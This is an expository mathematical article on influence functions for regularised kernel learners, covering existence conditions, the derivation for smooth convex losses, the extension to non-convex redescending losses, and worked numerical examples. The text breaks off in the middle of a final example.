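# Influence functions for regularised kernel learners: when they exist and what they say about one training example

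## Kernel learners and the derivative with respect to one data point

A kernel learner predicts by scoring how similar a new input is to each training input, then adding up the scores, each multiplied by a coefficient computed from the data. Support vector machines are kernel learners, and so is kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty. An influence function is the derivative of a fitted model with respect to the weight on one data point. It comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when part of the data is wrong or atypical. A kernel learner's fitted model is a curve over the inputs (a surface, if there are several input variables), so its influence function is a curve too. The height of that curve at an input x is the rate at which the prediction at x changes as the chosen data point gains weight.

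### Kernels and the space they generate

The inputs can be numbers, images or strings of text, as long as there is a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) requires this score to be an inner product, k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, for some feature map Φ that sends each input to a vector. Equivalently, for any finite list of inputs x_i and any real numbers c_i, the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over all i and j must never be negative, where K is the Gram matrix with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j).

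The standard example is the Gaussian kernel, which for real-valued inputs is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ(x − x′)²). *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) uses it with γ = 0.1 on a simulated data set of 101 inputs evenly spaced from −5 to 5, each with an output equal to the input plus standard normal noise. At this γ, the similarity between two inputs is 0.90 when they are one unit apart, 0.08 when they are five units apart, and practically zero when they are at opposite ends of the data.

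One choice of feature map is Φ(x) = k(x, ·), which in the Gaussian case is a bump of height 1 centred at x. Adding such bumps together, with positive and negative weights, produces a large collection of smooth curves. If one curve has weights α_i on bumps at x_i and another has weights β_j on bumps at x′_j, their inner product is the sum of α_i β_j k(x_i, x′_j) over all pairs. These curves and the limits of their convergent sequences form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, written H.

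The word "reproducing" refers to an identity that follows at once from this inner product:

f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ for every f in H.

The value of f at x is the inner product of f with the bump at x. Prediction at a fixed input is therefore linear in f, even when f is a nonlinear function of x, and much of the later calculus relies on this linearity. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the inner product also shows that |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times the square root of k(x, x), which for the Gaussian kernel is ‖f‖.

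The norm limits steepness as well as height. The same inequality applied to two inputs gives |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) in the Gaussian case. With γ = 0.1, a curve that drops from +1 to −1 over five units must have a squared norm of at least 2.2, while the same drop over one unit requires at least 21. A penalty on ‖f‖² therefore discourages sudden changes in f. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* reaches the same conclusion through Fourier analysis. For kernels that depend only on x − x′, the squared norm weights each frequency in f in inverse proportion to the kernel's strength at that frequency. A Gaussian kernel has very little strength at high frequencies, so the penalty on them is large.

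### The regularised risk and its minimiser

Fitting requires a loss L(y, t), the cost of predicting t when the true output is y. Squared loss, (y − t)², is the familiar choice. If (X, Y) has distribution P, the learner picks the f in H that minimises the regularised risk

E_P L(Y, f(X)) + λ‖f‖², with λ > 0.

In practice P is unknown and there is only a sample (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). The learner then minimises

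(1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖².

This is the first expression with P replaced by the empirical distribution P_n, which puts mass 1/n on each training pair, so the same theory covers both cases. We write f_P for the minimiser.

Christmann and Steinwart show that a minimiser exists and is unique when the loss is convex in the prediction, the kernel is bounded, and the tails of the output distribution are light enough to keep the average loss finite. The minimiser is unique because the penalty is strictly convex. The penalty also bounds the norm of f_P. The regularised objective is no larger at f_P than at the zero function, so λ‖f_P‖² is at most the average loss of predicting 0 everywhere.

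The space H is usually infinite-dimensional, which sounds like bad news for anyone who wants to compute f_P. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. For a sample, every minimiser has the form

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x),

a weighted sum of kernels at the n training inputs. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, credit the squared-loss case to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1971 and give a short proof for general losses. Split any candidate f into a part built from the training bumps and a remainder v orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property v is zero at every training input, so it has no effect on the loss. It does add ‖v‖² to the squared norm. Dropping v always lowers the objective, and hence a minimiser has v = 0. Convexity plays no part in this argument, although without it the objective may have several local minima.

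For squared loss, the weights solve the linear system (K + nλI)α = y, which for the simulated data above means 101 equations in 101 unknowns. Each α_i is the coefficient on one bump when all the other examples are present, so it does not measure the importance of training example i. If example i is removed, every other coefficient changes too. Measuring the example's effect on the fit must account for these changes, which requires a derivative of the whole fitting procedure.

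### Hampel's derivative and Tukey's finite version

The Swiss-based statistician Frank Hampel supplied the idea. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the object as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". A functional here is a rule that takes a whole probability distribution as its argument. The kernel learner is such a rule: feed in P, and out comes the function f_P. To differentiate it, mix a little of one data point into P. Let z = (x, y) be the point and δ_z the distribution with all its mass at z. The influence function at z is

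IF(z; P) = lim (f_{(1−ε)P + εδ_z} − f_P) / ε, as ε falls to 0,

provided the limit exists. The point z can be a training example, but it need not be. Robust statisticians often place z far from all the data, to find out how much damage one gross error could do.

In classical regression the estimate is a list of coefficients, and its influence function is a list of the same length. For a kernel learner, the influence function is an element of H. As *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) points out, its value at any input is the rate of change of the prediction there. Convergence in H is a strong requirement. With a Gaussian kernel, a function with a small norm is small everywhere, so if the limit exists in H, the difference quotients for the predictions converge uniformly over all inputs.

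John Tukey's sensitivity curve does the same job without a limit. Fit the learner to n − 1 points, add z, fit again, and multiply the change by n:

SC_n(z) = n · (f fitted to z_1, …, z_{n−1} and z, minus f fitted to z_1, …, z_{n−1}).

Adding one point z to n − 1 others is the same as mixing δ_z into P_{n−1} with ε = 1/n. The sensitivity curve is therefore Hampel's difference quotient at ε = 1/n, and it exists whenever both fits do. It requires a second fit for every z of interest, whereas the influence function, for smooth losses, has an explicit formula that needs only the original fit.

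### Three ways to perturb one point

People use the phrase "influence of a training example" for at least three different perturbations, and the differences are easy to overlook.

Hampel's version uses contamination, which scales P by 1 − ε and adds mass ε at the point z = (x, y), so the total mass stays at 1. The objective becomes (1 − ε) E_P L(Y, f(X)) + ε L(y, f(x)) + λ‖f‖².

Upweighting a data point (x, y) by ε does not change the weights of the other points. The objective becomes E_P L(Y, f(X)) + ε L(y, f(x)) + λ‖f‖², so the total weight on the data rises to 1 + ε. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines influence this way for models with finitely many parameters.

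Removing a training example is the same as upweighting it by ε = −1/n. Its loss has weight 1/n, so this cancels the loss exactly and leaves the other n − 1 terms unchanged.

The first two derivatives differ only because of the penalty. Dividing the contamination objective by 1 − ε leaves its minimiser unchanged and gives the objective for upweighting by ε/(1 − ε), except that the penalty rises from λ to λ/(1 − ε). Contamination therefore shrinks the fit slightly as well as moving it towards z. If λ were zero, the two derivatives would agree.

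Suppose ten training examples share the input x₀ on the real line, with outputs that average 2, and one of them has output 6. The learner uses squared loss, a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.25. By the representer theorem, the fitted function is a single bump at x₀ with height t and squared norm t². The best height is the average output divided by 1 + λ, or 1.6. Contamination at the example with output 6 raises the peak at a rate of (6 − 2)/1.25 = 3.2, and upweighting that example raises it at a rate of (6 − 1.6)/1.25 = 3.52. In both cases the influence function is also a bump at x₀. With γ = 0.1, the contamination rate falls from 3.2 at x₀ to about 0.26 five units away.

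Removing an example by upweighting gives a different result from refitting without it. Setting ε = −1/10 in the upweighting objective gives a new height of 1.217, a drop of 0.383. Rerunning the software on the other nine examples with the same λ gives 1.244, a drop of 0.356, because the software then averages over nine losses instead of ten and so gives each a little more weight against the penalty. The relative gap remains with more data, since both drops shrink like 1/n and, with the same average and λ, their ratio approaches 3.52/3.2, or 1.1. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so removing an example also removes its share of the penalty, and their version of removal matches the rerun. In what follows, removal means the first version, in which the remaining examples keep weight 1/n each and λ is unchanged.

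### From regression diagnostics to training data

Removal has its own history, which began in applied regression rather than in the theory of robust estimation. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed to judge each data point by deleting it, refitting, and measuring how far the coefficients move relative to their confidence region. For least squares this takes no refitting at all, since an exact formula gives the answer from the original fit. One of Cook's examples is a data set that relates US employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year with the largest studentised residual, the usual sign of an outlier, is 1956, yet deleting it matters little. The year that matters most is 1951, whose deletion moves the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region. Neither the residuals nor the variances of the predictions, looked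 at separately, would have singled it out. (Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.)

The two lines of work soon met. Cook (1986) cited several attempts to justify diagnostics based on changing the weight of a case, all using Hampel's influence curve.

Machine learning researchers came to the idea late. Koh and Liang wanted to explain a prediction by tracing it back to the training data, so they asked what the model would have predicted without a given example. Retraining once per example is far too slow for a large model, but multiplying the derivative by −1/n gives an estimate of the effect of removal. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, date the revival of interest within deep learning to Koh and Liang's paper. *Under the Influence* (2026) now counts influence functions among the most widely studied approaches to finding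 the training examples behind a model's behaviour, and software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to large language models. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually reweighting or filtering the data.

Kernel learners are useful for testing what the derivative can be trusted to do, because both the fit and the perturbation can be written exactly. The first question is whether the limit exists. The function f_P solves a minimisation problem, and its definition does not guarantee that it changes smoothly with ε. A loss with a corner may give it a kink, and a non-convex loss may let it jump from one local minimum of the objective to another. The second question is whether the limit, if it exists, predicts the effect of removing an example.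 Hampel's limit concerns a vanishing amount of added weight, whereas removal takes away a fixed amount, 1/n. In the ten-example case, the upweighting derivative predicts a drop of 0.352, and the true drop is 0.383.

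## How the influence function is derived for smooth convex losses

If the loss is convex and has two continuous derivatives, and the kernel and data meet mild conditions, the influence function exists at every point z and has an explicit formula. Christmann and Steinwart proved this for regression in 2007. They replace the minimisation with an equation that only f_P solves, then work out how the solution moves when the data distribution changes.

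### The equation behind the fit

There has to be a minimiser before anyone can differentiate it, both for P and for the mixtures (1 − ε)P + εδ_z. The danger comes from extreme outputs. If the outputs follow a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, then the average squared loss is infinite for every f in H, and there is nothing to minimise. Christmann and Steinwart exclude such cases by limiting how fast the loss can grow. They say that L has type (a, p) if, for some constant c,

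L(y, t) ≤ c(a(y) + |t|^p + 1),

and they assume that a(Y) has a finite mean under P. Squared loss has type (y², 2), so in that case the outputs need a finite second moment. This is the tail condition behind the unique minimiser f_P. The mixtures satisfy it too, because one added point contributes only the finite number a(y).

Now move f a little way in some direction h, to f + sh. The average loss changes at the rate E_P[L′(Y, f(X))h(X)]. By the reproducing property h(X) = ⟨h, Φ(X)⟩, so this rate is the inner product of h with

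E_P[L′(Y, f(X))Φ(X)],

an average of bumps, each multiplied by the slope of the loss at its data point. The penalty changes at the rate 2λ⟨f, h⟩. At the minimiser the two rates must cancel for every h, which gives

2λf_P + E_P[L′(Y, f_P(X))Φ(X)] = 0.

Because the regularised risk is convex, the converse holds too, and any f that solves this equation is the minimiser.

On a sample, the equation is the representer theorem with its coefficients filled in: α_i = −L′(y_i, f(x_i))/(2λn). For squared loss this is (y_i − f(x_i))/(λn), so each bump has a weight proportional to its example's residual. (The same representation holds for convex losses with corners, with a subgradient in place of L′.)

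### Differentiating the equation

Let z = (x, y) be the contaminating point and write f_ε for the minimiser under (1 − ε)P + εδ_z. It solves G(ε, f_ε) = 0, where

G(ε, f) = 2λf + (1 − ε)E_P[L′(Y, f(X))Φ(X)] + εL′(y, f(x))Φ(x).

Suppose for a moment that f_ε is a differentiable function of ε. The chain rule then says that the derivative of G in ε, plus the derivative of G in f applied to the influence function, must be zero. At ε = 0 the derivative in ε is

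L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x) − E_P[L′(Y, f_P(X))Φ(X)],

and the derivative in f is the linear operator

S = 2λ·identity + E_P[L″(Y, f_P(X)) Φ(X)⊗Φ(X)].

Here Φ(X)⊗Φ(X) is the operator that turns a function g into g(X)Φ(X), so Sg = 2λg + E_P[L″(Y, f_P(X))g(X)Φ(X)]. This is the curvature operator, the second derivative of the regularised risk at f_P. In a model with finitely many parameters it would be the Hessian matrix. Solving for the influence function gives

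IF(z; P) = S⁻¹E_P[L′(Y, f_P(X))Φ(X)] − L′(y, f_P(x))S⁻¹Φ(x).

That calculation is valid only if f_ε is differentiable in ε, which is the hard part to prove. A unique minimiser does not guarantee it. For example, the function t⁴/4 − εt is strictly convex in the real variable t, and its only minimiser is the cube root of ε, which has infinite slope at ε = 0. This happens because the curvature, 3t², is zero at t = 0. Adding a penalty λt² makes the slope at ε = 0 equal to 1/(2λ).

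The implicit function theorem, which works in a Hilbert space much as it does in calculus, makes this observation rigorous. Suppose G is continuously differentiable, equals zero at (0, f_P), and has a derivative in f at that point with a bounded inverse. Then for all small ε, the equation G(ε, f) = 0 has exactly one solution near f_P, and that solution is a continuously differentiable function of ε. It remains to check that G is continuously differentiable and that S has a bounded inverse.

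Hable (2010) shows in *Asymptotic Normality of Support Vector Machine Variants and Other Regularized Kernel Methods* how smoothness carries over from one data pair to the average over P. When f changes to f + h, the slope of the loss at (x, y) changes by L″(y, f(x))h(x), up to an error that is small compared with |h(x)|. Since the kernel is bounded, |h(x)| is at most a constant times ‖h‖. The error divided by |h(x)| is at most twice the bound on L″ over the range of predictions involved, so by the dominated convergence theorem its average over P vanishes as ‖h‖ → 0.

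The implicit function theorem needs an interval on both sides of zero, but for ε < 0 the mixture may have negative weight at z, and then it is no longer a probability distribution. Christmann and Steinwart define G for such signed measures anyway, and use convexity to identify the solution with the minimiser only when ε lies between 0 and 1. That suffices for Hampel's limit, in which ε approaches zero from above. If z is one of n training examples, the mixture is still a probability distribution for slightly negative ε. Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008) point out in *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* that ε = −1/(n − 1) gives the distribution of the sample without z, with no weight on z and 1/(n − 1) on each of the other examples.

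### Why the curvature operator has an inverse

A square matrix that sends no nonzero vector to zero has an inverse, but in an infinite-dimensional space this condition does not guarantee a bounded inverse. For example, the operator that divides the j-th coordinate of a vector by j sends only zero to zero, but undoing it multiplies the j-th coordinate by j, which can make a vector of length 1 arbitrarily long. The part of S that comes from the data also lacks a bounded inverse. On a sample of n points, it even sends some nonzero vectors in H to zero, because every output is a combination of the same n kernel functions.

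The penalty repairs this. For any g in H,

⟨g, Sg⟩ = 2λ‖g‖² + E_P[L″(Y, f_P(X))g(X)²] ≥ 2λ‖g‖²,

because a convex loss has L″ ≥ 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖Sg‖ ≥ 2λ‖g‖, so S cannot shrink any function by more than the factor 2λ. It follows that S is one-to-one and that its range is closed. S is also symmetric, so a function orthogonal to the whole range would have to satisfy Sg = 0, and only g = 0 does. The range is therefore all of H, and S⁻¹ exists with norm at most 1/(2λ).

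Christmann and Steinwart give a longer proof. They first show that the data part of S is a compact operator, which roughly means that finite-dimensional operators approximate it well. To do this, they restrict P to compact sets that hold all but a fraction 1/n of its mass. They then apply the Fredholm alternative, a theorem under which the identity plus a compact operator is onto exactly when it is one-to-one. Hable argues the same way. The direct bound doesn't require compactness, and it also gives the constant 1/(2λ). It shows that this step needs only a positive lower bound on S, which some non-convex losses also provide.

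### The theorem and its hypotheses

Theorem 15 of Christmann and Steinwart's 2007 paper combines these steps. Let k be a bounded, continuous kernel with RKHS H, on inputs from a closed set of real vectors. Let L be a nonnegative convex loss of some strong type (a, p), which means that L′ and L″ exist and that L, L′ and L″ all satisfy the growth bound above. Let P be a distribution for which a(Y) has a finite mean, and let λ be positive. Then, for every point z, the influence function exists in H and is given by the formula just derived.

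Convexity makes the minimiser unique, ensures that any solution of the equation is the minimiser, and gives S its lower bound. Because the kernel is bounded, the functions in H are bounded and the bumps Φ(x) stay below a fixed norm, so the averages in G and S are finite. Gaussian kernels are bounded on any input space, but non-constant polynomial kernels are bounded only if the inputs are. The kernel's continuity makes Φ continuous, which Christmann and Steinwart use to average functions over P and to prove compactness.

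The strong type condition guarantees that the derivatives in the formula exist and have finite averages. Squared loss satisfies it with a(y) = y², and the logistic loss for regression satisfies it with a(y) = |y|, since its slope is at most 1 in absolute value and its second derivative is at most 1/2. The theorem therefore covers squared loss whenever the outputs have a finite second moment, and logistic loss whenever |Y| has a finite mean. Huber's loss and the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression do not satisfy the condition for any a, because each lacks a second derivative at certain residuals.

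Christmann and Steinwart remark that the proof still works if an arbitrary distribution replaces the point mass δ_z, as long as a(Y) also has a finite mean under that distribution. Without this condition the result can fail. For example, if a fraction ε of Cauchy outputs is mixed into a well-behaved P, the expected squared loss becomes infinite for every f, however small ε is. Christmann and Steinwart then set the fitted function to zero by convention, so the fit jumps. This problem affects only the idealised learner fitted to the whole population, because the empirical distribution of a finite data set has finite moments of every order.

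For many losses, replacing L(y, t) with the shifted loss L(y, t) − L(y, 0) removes the condition on P. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, describe this as a version of an idea that Huber used in 1967 for parametric models. The subtracted amount does not depend on the prediction, so any existing minimiser stays the same. If the absolute slope of L never exceeds a constant, the shifted loss is at most that constant times |t|, and its average is finite for every P. Christmann, Van Messem and Steinwart used this in 2009 to prove existence without any condition on P. As *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* restates the theorem, the loss must be convex with continuous and bounded L′ and L″, the kernel must be bounded and continuous, and the inputs may come from any complete separable metric space. A practitioner can check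 all of this without knowing the distribution. Notably, the theorem does not cover squared loss with unbounded outputs.

The first results were for classification. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gave conditions for the influence function of a classifier to exist, and treated kernel logistic regression, support vector machines, least squares and the AdaBoost loss as special cases. With labels y = ±1, the moment condition holds automatically. A margin loss φ(yf(x)) has slope L′ = yφ′(yf(x)) and second derivative L″ = φ″(yf(x)), so the label affects the curvature only through the margin. The hinge loss of the standard support vector machine has a corner, so the smooth formula does not apply to it directly.

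A small case shows the formula at work on a loss that is not quadratic. Suppose ten examples share one input x₀, seven with label +1 and three with label −1, and the learner uses logistic loss, φ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)), with a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.05. The fitted function is a bump of height t, and the equation for it reduces to

0.1t + 1/(1 + e^(−t)) = 0.7,

with solution t = 0.583. The operator S multiplies the bump by 0.1 + 0.230 = 0.330, where 0.230 is the second derivative of the loss at the fit. Contamination with a positive label raises the bump at a rate of 0.3/0.330 = 0.91, and contamination with a negative label lowers it at a rate of 0.7/0.330 = 2.12. The less common label has more than twice the effect.

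### What the two terms measure

The formula becomes easier to read after one substitution. The equation for the fit says that E_P[L′(Y, f_P(X))Φ(X)] equals −2λf_P. Putting this in gives

IF(z; P) = −S⁻¹[2λf_P + L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)].

Debruyne and colleagues state the theorem in this form, except that they differentiate the loss with respect to the residual y − f(x), which flips the sign in front of L′.

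The term −2λS⁻¹f_P, which we call the shrinkage term, does not depend on z. It arises because contamination reduces the weight of the other data points relative to the penalty, which shrinks the fit slightly. Differentiating the equation for the fit with respect to λ shows that the fit changes at rate −2S⁻¹f_P, so the shrinkage term is λ times this rate. Its inner product with f_P is negative unless f_P is zero, so on its own it reduces the norm of the fit, although it may increase the prediction at a particular input.

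The rest, −L′(y, f_P(x))S⁻¹Φ(x), belongs to the point z. The number −L′(y, f_P(x)) depends on how badly the model fits z, and for squared loss it is twice the residual. The function S⁻¹Φ(x) depends on the input x but not on the output y. If S consisted of the penalty alone, this function would be the bump Φ(x) divided by 2λ. The curvature from the data reduces it in the directions where other examples constrain the model. Christmann and Steinwart compare this with M-estimators, the standard robust estimators for linear regression, whose influence functions also combine an inverse matrix, a factor for the residual and a factor for the input. Since the shrinkage term is the same for every z, only the term for z itself can make the influence grow without limit as z moves.

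In the earlier squared-loss case, ten outputs at x₀ average 2, λ is 0.25 and the fitted height is 1.6. Here S multiplies the bump by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The penalty alone would multiply it by 0.5, so the data reduce the response to a given push to a fifth. For the example with output 6, L′ is −2(6 − 1.6) = −8.8, so its own term is 8.8/2.5 = 3.52. The shrinkage term is −0.5 × 1.6/2.5 = −0.32, and the two terms add up to the contamination rate of 3.2.

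An example that the model fits perfectly has L′ = 0, but its influence function in Hampel's sense is not zero, because the shrinkage term remains. Contaminating the data with an output of 1.6, which the model fits perfectly, lowers the peak at a rate of 0.32. An output of 2, the average of the data, has zero influence.

The shrinkage term gives the influence function mean zero, because it cancels the average of the point's own terms over P, which is 2λS⁻¹f_P. Debruyne and colleagues describe an expansion that uses this property, in which the fit to a random sample differs from f_P by approximately (1/n) Σ IF(z_i; P). This average of independent terms with mean zero suggests a central limit theorem, and Hable proves one for smooth convex losses under somewhat stronger conditions on the kernel and the inputs. The difference between the two fits, multiplied by √n, converges in distribution to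 a Gaussian random function in H with mean zero. A derivative along one fixed direction is not enough for this proof, because the empirical distribution approaches P from a direction that varies with the sample. Hable therefore proves the stronger property of Hadamard differentiability, which allows the direction to vary as the step shrinks.

### Reconciling the formulas of statistics and machine learning

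Hable's version of the derivative covers more than contamination. If P changes to P + sμ, where μ is a finite signed measure, the fit changes at the rate

−S⁻¹E_μ[L′(Y, f_P(X))Φ(X)],

provided all weights stay nonnegative for small s of either sign, as they do when z is a training example. Contamination is the choice μ = δ_z − P, and the −P in it produces the shrinkage term. Upweighting is the choice μ = δ_z, which leaves only the point's own term.

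Koh and Liang's formula for upweighting looks like this second case. For a model with parameters θ it is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the example's loss, with no separate term for the penalty. But their loss includes the penalty, so for a kernel learner each example's loss is L(y, f(x)) + λ‖f‖². The average of these losses is the regularised risk, so the Hessian is still S. The gradient for one example, however, is now L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x) + 2λf_P, and the formula becomes

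−S⁻¹[2λf_P + L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)],

which is Hampel's influence function exactly. The reason is that extra weight ε on such an example also raises the total penalty to (1 + ε)λ. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + ε restores the penalty to λ and leaves the data contaminated by a fraction ε/(1 + ε), which for small ε is practically ε.

The table gives the rates for the ten-example case with squared loss.

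| Change to the data | Derivative of the fitted function | Change in height at x₀, output 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination by z | −S⁻¹[2λf_P + L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)] | 3.20 |
| Upweighting z, penalty kept separate | −S⁻¹[L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)] | 3.52 |
| Upweighting z, penalty folded into each loss | −S⁻¹[2λf_P + L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)] | 3.20 |
| Moving weight from z to z′ = (x′, y′) | −S⁻¹[L′(y′, f_P(x′))Φ(x′) − L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)] | −3.20 if z′ has output 2 |

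The last row is the kernel version of a formula that Koh and Liang use to study altered training examples. It is the same with or without folding because the penalty's share cancels.

The two literatures therefore differ in which terms they include in the gradient. A program that differentiates the bare loss and inverts the Hessian of the penalised risk computes the upweighting derivative. If it also differentiates the penalty, it computes the contamination derivative. At any fixed input, the two derivatives differ by the same amount for every training example, so both give the same ranking from most positive to most negative influence. Their signs and absolute sizes can differ: in the ten-example case, a training example with output 1.9 has a contamination rate of −0.08 and an upweighting rate of +0.24.

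The step size also depends on the convention. To estimate the effect of removing one example and rerunning the learner, Koh and Liang multiply the derivative by −1/n, while Debruyne and colleagues multiply the same derivative by −1/(n − 1). Both steps describe the same deletion, because ε = −1/n in Koh and Liang's upweighting corresponds to a contamination of ε/(1 + ε) = −1/(n − 1). For the example with output 6, the first step gives an estimated drop of 0.320 and the second gives 0.356, which matches the rerun. The second estimate's exact match is special to this case, where all the inputs coincide and the fitted height is a linear function of the amount of contamination.

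### Computing the formula on a sample

The operator S acts on an infinite-dimensional space, but on a sample the calculation reduces to a system of n equations. Let g be the influence function of one example and r the function −[2λf + L′(y, f(x))Φ(x)], so that Sg = r. Evaluating both sides at the training inputs gives

(2λI + KD/n)v = (r(x_1), …, r(x_n)),

where v lists the values g(x_1), …, g(x_n), K is the Gram matrix, and D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives L″(y_i, f(x_i)). Once v is known, the value at any other input x′ follows from the same equation:

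g(x′) = [r(x′) − (1/n) Σ L″(y_j, f(x_j)) v_j k(x_j, x′)] / (2λ).

For squared loss, every second derivative is 2, so the matrix on the left becomes (2/n)(K + nλI). Debruyne and colleagues note that this is a constant multiple of the matrix from the original fit. If the inverse from that fit has been saved, computing the influence of each training example takes only one more matrix–vector product. For the simulated data with 101 inputs, inverting one 101 × 101 matrix yields the fit and all 101 influence functions.

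## The second-derivative condition when the loss is not convex

Some non-convex losses also give the curvature operator S a positive lower bound, at least at the fitted function, and the formula for the influence function is then still well defined. But without convexity, the regularised risk may have several local minima, and a small change in the data may change which one is lowest.

### Why give up convexity

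The slope of a convex loss cannot shrink as the prediction moves further from the output, so the points that the model fits worst pull hardest on the fit. A mislabelled example deep inside the wrong class therefore pulls at least as hard as any correctly labelled one. A redescending loss avoids this because its slope returns to zero for badly fitted points, which then stop pulling on the fit. That shrinking slope also means that a redescending loss is never convex.

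Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, wanted this property for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones and reweighting the training examples after each round. Their main example is the margin loss

φ(v) = (1 + eᵛ)⁻²,

which they multiply by 4. Without the 4, the slope is steepest at v = −ln 2, or about −0.69, where it equals −0.30. At a margin of −5 it is only −0.013, whereas the logistic loss has a slope of −0.99 there. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos had already proposed the same loss with 2v in place of v, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2009), where they argued that the usual reliance on convex losses is unnecessary.

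The gain can be large. The journal version, *Boosting in the Presence of Outliers* (Li and Bradic, 2018), includes a test on an artificial problem that Long and Servedio designed to defeat boosting with convex losses. Each example has 21 features with values ±1, and the true label is the majority vote of the features. Li and Bradic generated 20 data sets of 800 examples and flipped 10% of the labels. When tested on clean labels, boosting with the logistic loss had an average error of 22.6%, compared with 0.02% for their own algorithm.

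Those classifiers are sums of decision trees. To study influence, Li and Bradic switch to a kernel learner with the same loss and the penalty λ‖f‖², so their results hold for the kernel learner and are only suggestive for boosting.

### Curvature that is positive on average

For a margin loss, the identity that gave S its lower bound reads

⟨g, Sg⟩ = 2λ‖g‖² + E_P[φ″(Y f_P(X)) g(X)²].

Convexity makes φ″ non-negative at every example, but Li and Bradic point out that it is enough for the expectation to be non-negative for every g. Some examples can therefore have negative curvature, provided that other examples at the same inputs outweigh them.

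To see when this happens, fix an input x and write p for P(Y = 1 | x). A prediction t at x has expected loss pφ(t) + (1 − p)φ(−t). Let F\*(x) be the value of t that minimises it. The function F\* is the ideal classifier, the one a learner would choose with no penalty and no restriction to H. At a minimum the second derivative cannot be negative, so

pφ″(F\*(x)) + (1 − p)φ″(−F\*(x)) ≥ 0,

whatever the signs of the two terms.

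For the loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻², the ideal prediction is the log-odds, F\*(x) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose p = 0.2. Then F\*(x) = −1.39, so an example with label +1 has margin −1.39 and an example with label −1 has margin +1.39. The second derivatives of the loss at these margins are −0.1024 and 0.0896. The negative one is larger in size, but it applies to only a fifth of the examples, and the average is

0.2 × (−0.1024) + 0.8 × 0.0896 = 0.0512.

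The general formula is 2p²(1 − p)², which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Li and Bradic state the same expression, but their loss has a factor of 4, so it should be 8p²(1 − p)².

Their Lemma 4 turns this into a statement about distributions. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable and non-negative, with infimum zero. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss must have exactly one stationary point, which must be its global minimum. A prediction with the wrong sign must always have a higher expected loss than the best prediction. Under these conditions, E_P[φ″(Y F\*(X)) q(X)²] ≥ 0 for every distribution P and every measurable function q.

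This result covers F\* but not the learner's fit, which differs from F\* because of the penalty and because F\* need not belong to H. The second half of the lemma allows some distance between them. Suppose that p lies in [δ, 1 − δ] at every input, for some δ between 0 and ½, and that the averaged curvature at the ideal prediction is strictly positive for every p in that interval. Then there is a radius r > 0 such that the inequality still holds with F\* replaced by any G that is within r of F\* at every input. The proof uses continuity to get a radius for each p, and the compactness of [δ, 1 − δ] to get one radius for all of them.

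Theorem 3 applies the lemma to the fitted function. Suppose the loss and the class probabilities are as in the second half of the lemma, the kernel is bounded, and f_P is within r of F\* in the supremum norm. By the theorem, the influence function then exists and is given by the usual formula, with an explicit bound on its size. The journal version renumbers the lemma as Lemma 3 and keeps the theorem's number and hypotheses.

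Li and Bradic call the restriction on p a "low-noise" setting. The name is misleading, because the restriction requires each label to have probability at least δ at every input, which excludes noise-free labels.

The lemma does not say how large r is, but for the loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻² it can be worked out. If s is the fitted probability, so that the prediction is ln(s/(1 − s)), the averaged curvature is

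2s(1 − s)[2s − 3s² + p(2s − 1)].

For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is positive whenever the fitted odds are within a factor of 2 of the true odds. So r = ln 2 works for this loss, however small δ is. When the kernel is bounded, every function in H is bounded, so F\* must also be bounded if it is within ln 2 of one of them. The closeness condition therefore implies the condition on p.

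Closeness in the supremum norm is a strong requirement. If the true probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 across a boundary, F\* jumps from −1.39 to 1.39. With a continuous kernel f_P is continuous, so its supremum distance from F\* near the boundary is at least 1.39. The largest radius that works for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.87, so Theorem 3 does not apply. However, at both probabilities the averaged curvature is positive for every prediction between −0.87 and 0.87, so a fit that crosses zero at the boundary still has positive curvature there.

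A case where the hypotheses do hold shows the derivative at work. Suppose ten examples share the input x₀, two with label +1 and eight with label −1, and the learner uses this loss with a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.01. The fitted function is a bump whose height t solves

0.02t + 2s(1 − s)(s − 0.2) = 0, where s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

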